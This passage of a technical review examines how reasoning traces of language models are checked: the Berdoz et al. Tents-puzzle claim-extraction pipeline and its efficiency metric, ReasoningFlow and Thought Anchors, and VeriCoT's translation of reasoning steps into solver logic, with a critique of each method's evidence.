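| Suppose there is a tent at (1,1). | Tent (1,1) | tentative | branch 1 |
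| Then there is no tent at (1,3). | NotTent (1,3) | derived | branch 1 |
| But then column 1 would have two tents, which is impossible. | Contradiction | derived | branch 1 |
| So there is no tent at (1,1). | NotTent (1,1) | derived | main line |

Only the opening assumption has the status "tentative". The claim about (1,3) follows from that assumption, because row 1 has only one tent, but the claim is false on the actual board. A checker that exempted only tentative claims would count this claim as an error, so the checker must use each claim's scope as well as its status.

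The last sentence returns to the main line because it no longer depends on the assumption. The change is easy to see in this passage, but a model may write "hmm, let me look at column 4 instead" without indicating whether it has dropped the assumption. GPT-5.2 then has to judge where the branch ends. It can close the branch too late and treat ordinary claims as hypothetical, or close it too early and treat hypothetical claims as the model's settled view. An assumption made inside another assumption opens a further branch, which makes both mistakes more likely.

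### Merging and screening

After extraction, the pipeline reduces the two lists for each chunk to a single list for the whole trace:

1. It combines the lists and removes exact duplicates.
2. It sends the combined claims to GPT-5.2 in batches of 200, with the text around their source sentences.
3. GPT-5.2 discards claims that the text doesn't contain and records too badly formed to use. It also corrects source sentences and small faults of form.
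4. The pipeline removes any remaining duplicates across the whole trace, puts the claims in order and numbers them.

The pipeline can remove duplicates and still keep repeated claims because it defines an occurrence as a claim paired with a sentence. If both routes find a tent at (3,1) in sentence 4, the pipeline needs only one record. A tent at (3,1) in sentence 8 is a separate occurrence, and the screening prompt instructs GPT-5.2 not to remove it.

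The routes may also return the same claim with different details. For example, one might mark a tent as derived and the other might mark it as tentative. The prompt specifies a "unified" list, so GPT-5.2 has to settle such differences. Its choice can matter as much as deleting a claim, because status and scope affect whether a false claim counts as an error.

Screening checks whether a claim is in the text, not whether it is true. A claim passes if at least one sentence states it, repeats it or uses it as a premise.

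Comparing a given claim with a few sentences is easier than finding every claim in a passage, so GPT-5.2 may well catch some of the claims it invented. But the same model does both jobs, so if it misreads a sentence during extraction, it may misread it the same way during screening. A batch of 200 claims is also a lot to check carefully in one reply.

### A worked example

The following trace excerpt, the patterns and the results are invented for illustration. The excerpt is about the four-by-four board and contains ten claim occurrences:

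1. Column 2 has 0 tents.
2. There is a tree at (4,1), so its tent goes at (3,1) or (4,2).
3. The second of these is out.
4. So there is a tent at (3,1).
5. Column 1 has 1 tent, so none are left to place there.
6. The top left corner stays empty.
7. There is a tree at (2,4).
8. To recap, there is a tent at (3,1).

Suppose the patterns recognise three wordings: "there is a tree at" and "there is a tent at", each followed by coordinates, and "column … has … tents", in the singular or plural. The example leaves out the step in which GPT-5.2 completes their list, to show what the patterns contribute on their own.

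| Claim | Sentence | Patterns | Language model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota, column 2: 0 | 1 | found | found |
| Tree (4,1) | 2 | found | found |
| TreeCandidate (3,1), (4,2) | 2 | missed | found |
| NotTent (4,2) | 3 | missed | found |
| Tent (3,1) | 4 | found | found |
| Quota, column 1: 1 | 5 | found | found |
| Remaining, column 1: 0 | 5 | missed | found |
| NotTent (1,1) | 6 | missed | found |
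| Tree (2,4) | 7 | found | found |
| Tent (3,1) | 8 | found | missed |
| NotTent (2,2) | none | not returned | invented |

The patterns find six claims, all of them in the trace. They miss "the top left corner stays empty" because it contains neither coordinates nor the word "tent". A looser pattern could find more claims but would also make mistakes. For example, a pattern that allowed other words between "tent" and the coordinates would match "its tent goes at (3,1)" in sentence 2 and record a possible placement as an actual one.

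The language model handles the looser wording and finds nine of the ten claims. It skips the recap, perhaps because it has already listed that tent. It also adds a claim that there is no tent at (2,2), which follows from sentence 1 but appears nowhere in the excerpt. The added claim is true, so it can be detected only by comparing the list with the text, not by checking it against the solution.

| List | In the trace | Not in the trace | Precision | Recall |
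|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Language model from scratch | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Both lists merged | 10 | 1 | 91% | 100% |
| After correct screening | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Merging can never lower recall, because the merged list includes every true claim from either list, but it can lower precision. Suppose two extractors each return the same nine correct claims and one incorrect claim, and the incorrect claims differ. The merged list then has nine correct claims out of 11, so its precision is 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for each extractor alone. The pipeline therefore needs a screening step after the merge.

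### When screening deletes a true claim

Now suppose screening removes the invented claim but also wrongly removes the recap in sentence 8 as a duplicate. Nine correct claims remain. Precision is still 100 per cent, but recall is back to 90 per cent, the same as for the language model alone. The recap was the only claim the patterns had added, so running them achieved nothing in this case.

If the merged list has recall R and screening keeps a share k of its true claims, the final recall is R × k. If screening wrongly deletes one true claim in twenty, recall is at most 95 per cent, even when the two routes together find every claim. GPT-5.2's task at this stage is to filter and repair, so it is unlikely to recover a claim that both routes missed.

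The harm depends on which claim screening deletes. Losing the recap does little harm, because the tent at (3,1) is still on the list from sentence 4. If screening deleted "no tent at (4,2)", which sentence 3 expresses only indirectly, the list would be missing one of the reasons for the tent at (3,1). The later search for deduction steps would then find a gap that isn't in the trace.

GPT-5.2 might delete a false claim because it looks wrong, and for anyone measuring errors this is the most serious kind of deletion. The model is prompted to judge whether the text contains the claim, but its answer may also depend on how plausible the claim is.

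A wrongly deleted claim doesn't appear on the final list, so a reader can find it only by rereading the whole trace or comparing the lists from before and after screening.

### The case for two routes, and the missing test

Berdoz and colleagues say the design "balances precision and recall while reducing the reliance on a single extractor". They describe the patterns as high-precision and the from-scratch extraction as high-recall. This is plausible, and the worked example shows how the design could succeed, but they don't report measurements of the patterns' precision or the from-scratch extraction's recall.

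The most direct evidence would be an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Berdoz and colleagues don't report results with either the pattern route or the from-scratch route removed. They also don't report precision or recall for the extracted claims against a human-made list. *ReasoningFlow* (2025) criticises a similar gap in earlier work on premises and conclusions, including that of Ling and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues, which relied on language models to annotate traces without human supervision.

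The checks that Berdoz and colleagues report don't measure the extractor's recall. They repeated the extraction on the same traces and tried five other language models in place of GPT-5.2, which tests how much the results vary. However, an extractor that missed every Remaining claim would be perfectly consistent and still have poor recall. They also inspected 200 deduction steps by hand, but not the claims themselves.

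One comparison by Berdoz and colleagues suggests that rule-based extraction can have a large effect on the results. When they tested other language models as extractors, they left out the pipeline's deterministically extracted claims about the solution. With GPT-5.2 as the extractor, the average score for concentration on the solution was about 0.15 for each source model, compared with 0.82 to 0.95 when those claims were included. They warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The difference shows that these claims strongly affect the score, but not that the rules make the list of claims more accurate.

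How much the patterns help depends on which claims the language model misses. If the patterns miss 40 per cent of claims, the language model misses 10 per cent, and their misses are independent, the merged list misses only 4 per cent, but the misses may well not be independent. Patterns work on plain wording, so they can catch a plainly worded claim that the language model skipped, as in the recap. If the language model mostly misses oddly worded claims, the patterns will miss them too, and merging the lists will add almost nothing.

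Long traces repeat the same facts many times, so a language model may stop listing them even when they are stated plainly. If so, the patterns would mainly recover repeats, which would help with tracing the order of the reasoning but add few new claims.

The completion step makes the patterns' contribution even harder to isolate, because GPT-5.2 can add missing claims before the pattern route produces its list. Even if two routes were better than one, the gain might come from GPT-5.2 reading the text twice. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the full pipeline with one that runs the from-scratch prompt twice without patterns, on traces whose claims people have listed by hand.

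## Recovering deduction steps and checking claims in the ETH Zurich pipeline

After screening, the pipeline has a numbered list of claims but no record of which claims support which others. Berdoz and colleagues recover these links with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.2 they use to extract the claims. An ordinary program then checks the claims but not the links, so the only direct evidence of the links' quality is a sample that the researchers inspected by hand.

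### One target claim at a time

GPT-5-mini takes the claims in the order of the trace and skips tentative ones, since an assumption needs no derivation. For each target claim it receives:

- the claim itself
- the trace up to the last sentence that supports the claim
- all the claims extracted up to that point

It returns either one deduction step or an empty list. An empty list means that the claim counts as stated, like a tree or a row total copied from the puzzle. A step must belong to one of a fixed set of kinds. Tents has eight, where "line" means a row or a column:

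| Kind of step | What it concludes | Reason the trace gives |
|---|---|---|
| Count remaining | Remaining | It subtracts the tents already placed from the line's total. |
| Line block | NotTent | The line is full. |
| No touch | NotTent | The cell touches a tent. |
| Cell needs tree | NotTent | The cell has no tree beside it. |
| Only candidate | TreeCandidate or Tent | Only these cells are possible for one tree. |
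| Line candidates | LineCandidates or Tent | Only these cells are possible in one line. |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Certain claims can't all be true. |
| Tentative discharge | Tent or NotTent | The trace has finished testing an assumption. |

GPT-5-mini can't add claims of its own. If the trace clearly relies on a premise that isn't on the list, the model must enter the placeholder C_MISSING. It also gives each distinct claim only one derivation, so if a trace proves the same claim in two ways, the graph contains only one of the proofs.

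The prompt for this stage is permissive, although Berdoz and colleagues describe the stage as conservative. It requires GPT-5-mini to treat a claim as derived if any kind of step can reasonably explain it, and it encourages the use of C_MISSING to find derivations. Suppose the model states in its trace, without giving a reason, that a cell has no tent. The cell may well touch a tent or lie in a full row, so GPT-5-mini could supply a reason itself and make a guess look like a deduction.

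### A no-touch step

The human-written solution to the four-by-four board in the previous section places a tent at (1,3), meaning row 1, column 3. Its eighth sentence then excludes (1,4) and (2,3) because they are next to that tent. If the tent is claim C13 and "no tent at (1,4)" is claim C15, the correct record is:

```
rule:           R_NO_TOUCH
inputs:         [C13]
output:         C15
support_sents:  [S8]
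```

Row 1 has a total of one tent, which is already at (1,3), so a line-block step would also be a valid way to exclude (1,4). Recording that step would still be wrong, because the solver never mentions the total for row 1. GPT-5-mini has to identify the reason given in the text, even when a better one is available.

The next sentence places a tent at (3,4), beside the tree at (2,4). This only-candidate step needs the list of the tree's three possible cells and the exclusions of (1,4) and (2,3). If GPT-5-mini leaves out the exclusion of (2,3), two cells are still possible and the tent no longer follows. The graph would have a gap that the solution doesn't have.

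### A proof by contradiction

In the invented passage from the previous section, the tent at (3,1) is already in place and the model tests (1,1). GPT-5-mini would have to recover these steps:

| Claim | Where it belongs | Kind of step | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose there is a tent at (1,1). | branch 1 | none, because it is tentative | none |
| Then there is no tent at (1,3). | branch 1 | line block | row 1 is now full |
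| Column 1 would have two tents, which is impossible. | branch 1 | contradiction | the tents at (1,1) and (3,1), and the total for column 1 |
| So there is no tent at (1,1). | main line | tentative discharge | the assumption and the contradiction |

The last step is of the only kind that may lead from a branch back to the main line. For every other kind, the prompt requires the premises and the conclusion to have the same scope. This causes a problem in the third row, because the tent at (3,1) and the column total belong to the main line. Under a literal reading of the prompt, GPT-5-mini can't cite them unless the trace repeats them inside the branch, so it would have to enter C_MISSING for premises that are on its list.

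Tentative discharge also covers the opposite outcome, in which a trace keeps an assumption because no contradiction arose, although this doesn't prove the assumption. A model might assume there is a tent at (2,3), reach no contradiction within two sentences and keep the assumption, even though that cell is empty in the solution. The pipeline would still record the step, because an arrow in the graph means only that the model inferred one claim from another in the trace. The logic solver in *FoVer*, which tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, would reject the step.

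### Checking 200 steps by hand

Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen steps and found 151 (75.5 per cent) fully correct. They counted a step as wrong if it was missing even one premise. Most of the 49 errors were missing premises, and fewer were links that the trace didn't support.

A rate of three in four is less reassuring for anyone who wants to follow a whole argument. If errors were independent, the chance that five steps in a row are all correct would be

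0.755⁵ ≈ 0.245

or about 24 per cent. The sample is small enough that the true rate for single steps could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 81 per cent, which gives 16 to 35 per cent for five steps. Errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster in a few confusing traces, more of the other chains will be intact. But a deduction on a seven-by-seven board can easily be longer than five steps, and a single missing premise can cut a claim off from the tent it helped to place.

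The inspection also covered only steps that GPT-5-mini returned. If the model wrongly returned an empty list, there was no step to sample, so the 75.5 per cent figure measures precision, and recall is unknown.

*ReasoningFlow* tested five language models on a similar task, linking the steps of a reasoning trace, and compared their links with hand annotations of 31 mathematics and science traces. GPT-5-mini had the lowest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 0.425, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 0.646. The models had to choose among 14 kinds of link, including links to plans and expressions of doubt, so the scores don't carry over directly to Tents. But they suggest that GPT-5-mini was not the strongest available choice.

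People are also more lenient when they review finished links than when they write their own. In a separate sample of 30 traces in *ReasoningFlow*, an annotator edited links that a model had drawn, and the model's F1 score against the edited version was 0.869. The researchers warn that the score would probably be lower against annotations made from scratch. Berdoz and colleagues also judged finished steps, so their 75.5 per cent may be too high despite the strict criterion.

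### What the program checks

A program checks the claims without a language model. It compares claims about tents and excluded cells with the known solution, and claims about trees and totals with the clues on the board. It always returns the same verdict for the same claim.

The pipeline skips claims that depend on the current state of the board, such as "row 3 needs one more tent". To check one, it would have to reconstruct the partly filled board as it stood at that sentence, and a mistake in the reconstruction could make many later claims look false. The maze validator of Valmeekam and colleagues can keep track of the state because every line of a search log is an explicit operation. A prose trace contains retractions, half-finished assumptions and vague references, so the same method would be fragile there.

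State-dependent claims averaged less than 15 per cent of the total for every model and board size, but individual traces varied widely. For Kimi K2 Thinking on five-by-five boards, the average was 13 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so some traces must have had far more than 15 per cent.

Berdoz and colleagues expect errors in the skipped claims to show up soon afterward in claims the program does check. For example, if a model produces the false claim that row 3 is full, it may then exclude a cell that needs a tent. But if it corrects the mistake first or moves to another part of the board, the error never appears in the results.

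The program doesn't count an assumption as an error if the trace explicitly refutes it, so the supposed tent at (1,1) doesn't lower the model's score. The published rule is worded only for the claim that triggered the contradiction, so it doesn't clearly cover false claims that the model derived inside the branch, such as "there is no tent at (1,3)".

The exemption also applies only if the model states that it has reached a contradiction, which models don't always do. *ReasoningFlow* reports 161 proofs by contradiction in its 1,260 automatically annotated traces, compared with 2,514 places where a model moved from one assumption to another to try out cases. Those traces concern mathematics, science and debate questions, so the proportions in grid puzzles may differ. But if a model makes an assumption about one cell, then drops it for another without refuting it, a checker could mark everything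 the model derived along the way as false.

### Why a lucky guess scores as correct

Suppose a model writes "I'll just put a tent at (3,4)" without giving a reason. The program marks the claim correct because the solution has a tent there. Like PuzzleEval, it does not check the premises.

Some claims are easier to guess correctly than others. The four-by-four board has 13 cells without a tree, and three of them hold tents. For a randomly chosen cell among the 13, the claim that it holds a tent is right 23 per cent of the time, and the claim that it has no tent is right 77 per cent of the time. Claims about trees and totals are easier still, because the model only has to copy them from the prompt. A claim accuracy of 0.90 therefore combines copying, exclusion and placement, and separate scores for the three would be more informative.

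The recovered steps could help identify guesses, since a step without premises would stand out in the graph. This works poorly if GPT-5-mini invents a premise or misses a real one. Checking each step with a logic solver would be more reliable, but the solver would need the full set of premises, and missing premises are the most common error.

### Repeating the extraction

Because language models extract the claims, Berdoz and colleagues ran the extraction three times on the same traces and compared the results. They used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of claims that two lists share by the number of distinct claims in either:

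J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

| Source of the trace | Distinct claims, average | Overlap between runs, average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.0 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.7 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.7 | 0.98 |

An overlap of 0.79 means that two lists of 25 claims share about 22, and each contains about three that the other lacks. This is fairly good for computing a statistic about the whole trace, but less good for finding the first false claim, which could be among the three missing from a list.

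These lists were also short. In a later comparison by Berdoz and colleagues, graphs from solved boards between five-by-five and seven-by-seven averaged 168 claims. The overlap could be lower for longer traces because they have more chunks and more retractions.

Agreement between runs also doesn't establish accuracy. The regular expressions, for example, find the same claims every time, whether or not those claims are right.

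### How reasoning-flow efficiency works

Berdoz and colleagues built the graph mainly to calculate one number, reasoning-flow efficiency, written η. They intend it to measure how strongly a trace concentrates on the claims that make up the solution. The calculation treats the graph as a network of channels:

1. One unit of flow enters the graph, divided equally among the claims that have no premises.
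2. Each claim passes its flow along its outgoing arrows in equal shares. If it has no outgoing arrows, the flow leaves the graph.
3. The total flow through claim v is m(v). Dividing it by the sum for all claims gives a share, p(v).
4. The entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) measures how evenly these shares are spread.

The efficiency is then

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C\*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C\*| is the number needed to state the solution. If every claim carries the same flow, H equals log|V| and η is 0. If the flow is as concentrated as an equal split among |C\*| claims, η is 1.

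In their conference slides, Berdoz and colleagues compare two traces in which the same model solves the same puzzle. One has an efficiency of 0.059 and a sprawling graph, while the other has an efficiency of 0.362 and a compact graph. Grading only the answer would not reveal this difference.

However, the formula doesn't always match the idea behind it. For example, suppose one tent excludes a neighbouring cell, and that exclusion leads to a second tent. If we ignore the other premises to keep the arithmetic short, all three claims carry one unit of flow, so their shares are equal and η is 0, even though the argument is as direct as possible.

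Now suppose the model also lists six other cells that the first tent excludes, and never uses them. The first tent still carries one unit, but it has seven outgoing arrows, so each of the other eight claims carries only 1/7. The results are:

| | Direct argument | With six unused exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, \|V\| | 3 | 9 |
| log\|V\| | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Entropy, H | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Claims in the solution, \|C\*\| | 2 | 2 |
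| η | 0 | 0.26 |

Six dead ends have raised the efficiency, η, from 0 to 0.26. The formula gives a higher value when the flow is uneven, whether many premises meet in one conclusion or one claim has many unused consequences. Unused claims can lower η in other arrangements, and larger graphs tended to have lower values in the Tents data. But a high value alone doesn't establish that the reasoning was focused.

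### Why the score falls from above 0.8 to about 0.15

Berdoz and colleagues report η under two conventions. With GPT-5.2 as the extractor, average η was between 0.82 and 0.95 when the graphs included the rule-extracted claims about the solution, and about 0.15 when they didn't.

For Qwen3, the entropy was 3.66 under both conventions, so by the formula η can change only if |V| or |C\*| changes. The fall in η for this model therefore reflects how the researchers counted the claims, not a more scattered flow.

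Most of a value like 0.82 therefore comes from the rule-extracted solution claims and the way the formula counts them. The main analysis uses the convention without solution claims, which is more useful for studying the model's own reasoning. Efficiency also depends on how the flow is started or divided. Berdoz and colleagues tried seven alternatives, and the mean efficiency ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. The order of the traces changed less, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 against the original method.

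They also introduced errors into the graphs to measure how much η changed. On six-by-six and seven-by-seven boards, removing one claim or link, or adding one false link, changed η by about 4 or 5 per cent. Adding four false links changed it by 8 to 12 per cent on those boards and by 34 per cent on four-by-four boards. But if a quarter of the recovered steps have some error, a graph with 100 steps has about 25 faulty steps, far more than this test introduced.

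### Six extractors, one set of traces

Berdoz and colleagues repeated the extraction with five other language models to test whether the results depend on GPT-5.2. The table gives the average efficiency for each combination, excluding the rule-extracted solution claims. The last column is the mean of the three values before it.

| Extractor | Kimi traces | DeepSeek traces | Qwen3 traces | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
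| GPT-5.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| Kimi | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.217 |

The paper reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.9 per cent for η across extractors. But the six means in the table have an average of 0.183 and a standard deviation of 0.021, which gives about 12 per cent. The printed figure may be for the entropy instead, since calculating the entropy's coefficient of variation for each of the three sources and averaging the results gives 1.9 per cent.

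Even 12 per cent understates the differences for a single source. Depending on the extractor, efficiency ranges from 0.10 to 0.21 for the DeepSeek traces and from 0.15 to 0.29 for the Qwen3 traces. Someone comparing two reasoning models would have to use the same extractor for both.

The ranking is more stable. Berdoz and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's traces have the lowest efficiency with all six extractors. But with GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS, the margin is only 0.01, much less than the variation between runs. Kimi and Qwen3 have no consistent order.

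Berdoz and colleagues also report "no self-bias", meaning that no extractor systematically favours traces from its own model family. DeepSeek's low score for its own traces supports this. But Qwen3 gives its own traces 0.29, the highest value in the table, while the other five extractors give them 0.20 on average. One high value with a standard deviation of 0.05 could be chance, but the test is too small to rule out that Qwen3 favours its own traces. This concern doesn't apply to GPT-5.2, which has no traces of its own in the study.

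### What the solved and failed traces had in common

The main analysis covers 85 solved Tents traces: 35 from Kimi, 30 from Qwen3 and 20 from DeepSeek. They are spread fairly evenly over four board sizes, from four-by-four to seven-by-seven. Berdoz and colleagues calculated how closely η follows several other properties of a trace:

| Property | Correlation with η | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that support the solution | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
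| Claim accuracy | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Depth of the first error in the graph | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| Length in tokens | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Number of claims | −0.33 | −0.48 to −0.14 |

More efficient traces therefore tended to have more accurate claims and a later first error. The correlation with accuracy was modest, at 0.33, which accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation. The number of claims correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.67, so larger graphs tended to have a higher share of false claims. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to harder puzzles, which produce both larger graphs and more mistakes.

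The strongest correlation in the table, 0.55 between η and the share of claims that support the solution, may come partly from shared errors in the graph. Both measures come from the same recovered steps, so an omitted premise can change both at once.

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treated the 85 traces as independent observations. The researchers used three boards of each size and three traces per board for each model, so many of the traces are attempts at the same puzzle.

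Results for individual models are less consistent. The correlation between efficiency and claim accuracy is 0.46 for Qwen3, 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Kimi, and only Qwen3's is statistically significant. The correlation between efficiency and length is near zero within each board size, but within models it is −0.40 for both DeepSeek and Qwen3 and 0.18 for Kimi, which contradicts the paper's description of it as near zero at every level. Longer traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3 tended to be less efficient, and pooling all the traces hides this.

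Berdoz and colleagues also compared ten failed traces with 35 solved ones from boards of the same sizes:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Position of the first error, as a share of the graph's depth | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency, η | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Share of claims that support the solution | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |

The failed traces went wrong earlier and in more claims. This is useful to a developer because it suggests that the models didn't just slip at the end. But ten traces is a very small sample, and part of the accuracy gap is unavoidable, since a model that ends with a wrong grid will usually have stated some of its misplaced tents along the way.

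Even in the failed traces, most claims were true, so a user who saw only the claim accuracy of a single trace would have trouble telling whether the model had solved the puzzle.

### False steps that lead nowhere

A trace can contain many false claims and still succeed if its solution doesn't depend on them. Berdoz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between claim accuracy and the share of claims that support the solution, and concluded that exploration away from the solution is a major source of errors.

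*ReasoningFlow* examines this more directly by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the reasoning steps in mathematics and science traces from three reasoning models, then following the links from each faulty step. On average, 79.6 per cent of the faulty steps had no connection to a final answer, 6.0 per cent fed into a correct answer, and 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one.

Missing links could have produced this result by making errors look unused. The researchers read 30 of the supposedly unused steps and found that a missing link explained only 10 per cent of them. More often, the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. The judge was less reliable, since about a fifth of the errors it reported in another sample were not errors.

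When the researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's competition mathematics traces with a second annotating model, GPT-5.1, the share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.7 per cent. The share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 per cent. As with the six extractors for Tents, changing the model altered the finer measurements but not the broad pattern.

These results support recovering the deduction steps, even though the recovered steps contain errors. Unlike a list of claims, a graph can distinguish a false claim that made the answer wrong from one that the model abandoned, as long as the links around that claim are right.

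### Links in the text and links in the model

A graph of deduction steps describes the argument written in the trace. Berdoz and colleagues sometimes also describe η as a measure of the model's own "logical flow". This is accurate only if the model relies on the claims that the trace cites as premises, and the swapped-trace experiments with mazes give reason to doubt that it does.

The researchers behind *ReasoningFlow* tested the connection with a method called Thought Anchors, which Bogdan and colleagues published in 2025. To measure how much a later step depends on an earlier one, the method:

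1. records the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the later step
2. prevents the model from attending to any token of the earlier step
3. calculates the probabilities again
4. measures how far they have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages the logarithm over the tokens

The divergence at one token is Σ p log(p/q), summed over all the tokens the model could have written there, where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability with the earlier step hidden. A large value means that hiding the earlier step strongly affected the later one.

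The test used two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and Qwen2.5, on mathematics and science questions. If the models relied on the premises in the text, pairs with high scores should have matched the links in the graph. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the few steps just before it, so most of their success seems to have come from how close together the steps were.

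Faulty annotation explains only a small part of the mismatch. The researchers checked 30 pairs that had some of the highest scores but no link in the graph. The annotation was wrong in 23.3 per cent of them. In the rest, the two steps were connected only indirectly in the text or not at all.

The models may still have used their premises. Hiding one sentence may have little effect if the trace repeats the same fact elsewhere, and the score also responds to changes in wording unrelated to logic. *ReasoningFlow* cites a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues in which a probe trained on hidden states did recover the deductive links in artificial logic problems. Information about these links may therefore be present in a form that hiding sentences doesn't reveal.

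No comparable test exists for the Tents graphs. Researchers could run one on the open models that wrote the traces, for example by hiding the sentence that places the tent at (1,3) and checking whether the model becomes less likely to exclude (1,4). Without such a test, a developer may be able to tell from a low η that a trace is hard to follow, but can't conclude that the model's computation was equally scattered.

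## Translating reasoning steps into logic for a solver: VeriCoT and VeryTrace

A program can compare a claim about a Tents board with the known solution, but a question about tax law or medicine rarely comes with a list of correct intermediate claims. A checker can still test whether each step follows from the question, the source text and the earlier steps. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into a logical formula and a solver to test whether the formula follows. The solver applies logic exactly, but it checks only the formulas, so its verdict on a step is only as reliable as the translation.

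### How VeriCoT checks a chain

VeriCoT keeps a growing list of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start. It handles each step of the chain as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates the step into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. The supported part covers first-order logic ("for all" and "there exists") and simple arithmetic.
2. The solver, Z3, tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the new one.
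3. If they don't, Z3 tests whether they entail it. If so, the step passes.
4. If they do neither, Claude looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense. It translates these too, and VeriCoT drops any that contradict the accepted formulas.
5. Z3 repeats the entailment test with the new premises. If the step now follows, the step and its premises join the list.

A chain passes only if every step does.

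Z3 treats "age" and "years old" as unrelated symbols unless a formula connects them. VeriCoT therefore has Claude first try to translate a step with the symbols it has already defined. If they aren't enough, VeriCoT uses a second prompt to have Claude define new ones, and it stops trying to translate the step after three rounds.

### One step, from sentence to verdict

In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with their parent.

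| Step | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same statement, from the question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | An age is at most the current year minus the birth year (common sense). |
| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y(LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)) | the same rule for children under 21, from the document |
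| 4. Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

At step 2, the accepted formulas give Charlie's birth year but nothing about ages, so they neither entail nor contradict the claim. Claude then supplies the premise about ages. To test the claim again, Z3 receives the known facts, the new premise and the negation of the claim. Without the declarations, and with the facts about Bob left out, the query looks like this:

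```
(assert (= (birth_year charlie) 2005))
(assert (forall ((x Person) (y Int))
          (<= (age x y) (- y (birth_year x)))))
(assert (not (<= (age charlie 2023) 18)))
(check-sat)
```

The first two statements limit Charlie's age to 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the third makes him older than 18. No situation satisfies all three, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the step passes.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had instead given Charlie's age as at most 15. But their premise sets only an upper limit on his age, so the formulas allow him to be 10, and Z3 would find the claim undetermined. To show a contradiction, Z3 would also need a premise that makes him older than 15. The verdict on a false step can therefore depend on which premises the language model supplies.

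### What the failure labels mean

VeriCoT gives a failed step one of three labels:

- **Contradiction:** the accepted formulas entail the opposite of the step.
- **Ungrounded:** VeriCoT couldn't find a consistent set of premises from which the step follows.
- **Untranslatable:** the step doesn't fit the supported logic, or the translation still has syntax errors after several attempts.

An ungrounded step may be true, false or unsupported. In one chain printed in the paper, the model's output includes the claim that no animal eats another except the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT labels this step ungrounded, although it contradicts the source text, in which the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT adds premises only to support a step, so the sentence about the rabbit wasn't among the formulas.

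A step that can't be translated may still be reasonable. A chain about tax law fails because it notes that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the supported logic cannot express possibility. The chain would have done better on the test without this caveat.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of computer-generated facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA involves applying tax statutes to short cases. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

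| | ProofWriter (400) | BioASQ (340) | SARA (367) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, passing chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, failing chains | 60.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

VeriCoT describes a pass as a strong predictor of a right answer. This holds on ProofWriter, where passing chains were right far more often than failing ones. On BioASQ the difference is only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance because only about 86 chains passed. The eight-point difference on SARA is also uncertain, since it rests on about 56 passing chains. On all three datasets, most failing chains had right answers, and the most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step.

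When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, pass rates fell to 3.3 per cent on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on SARA. Nearly every pass therefore depends on premises that a language model found or made up.

### How a bad step can pass

Suppose a reasoning chain includes the claim that Charlie is at most 15, and Claude supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, minus three. The premise is wrong, but Z3 would accept both it and the claim, because the premise doesn't contradict Charlie's birth year and the claim follows from it.

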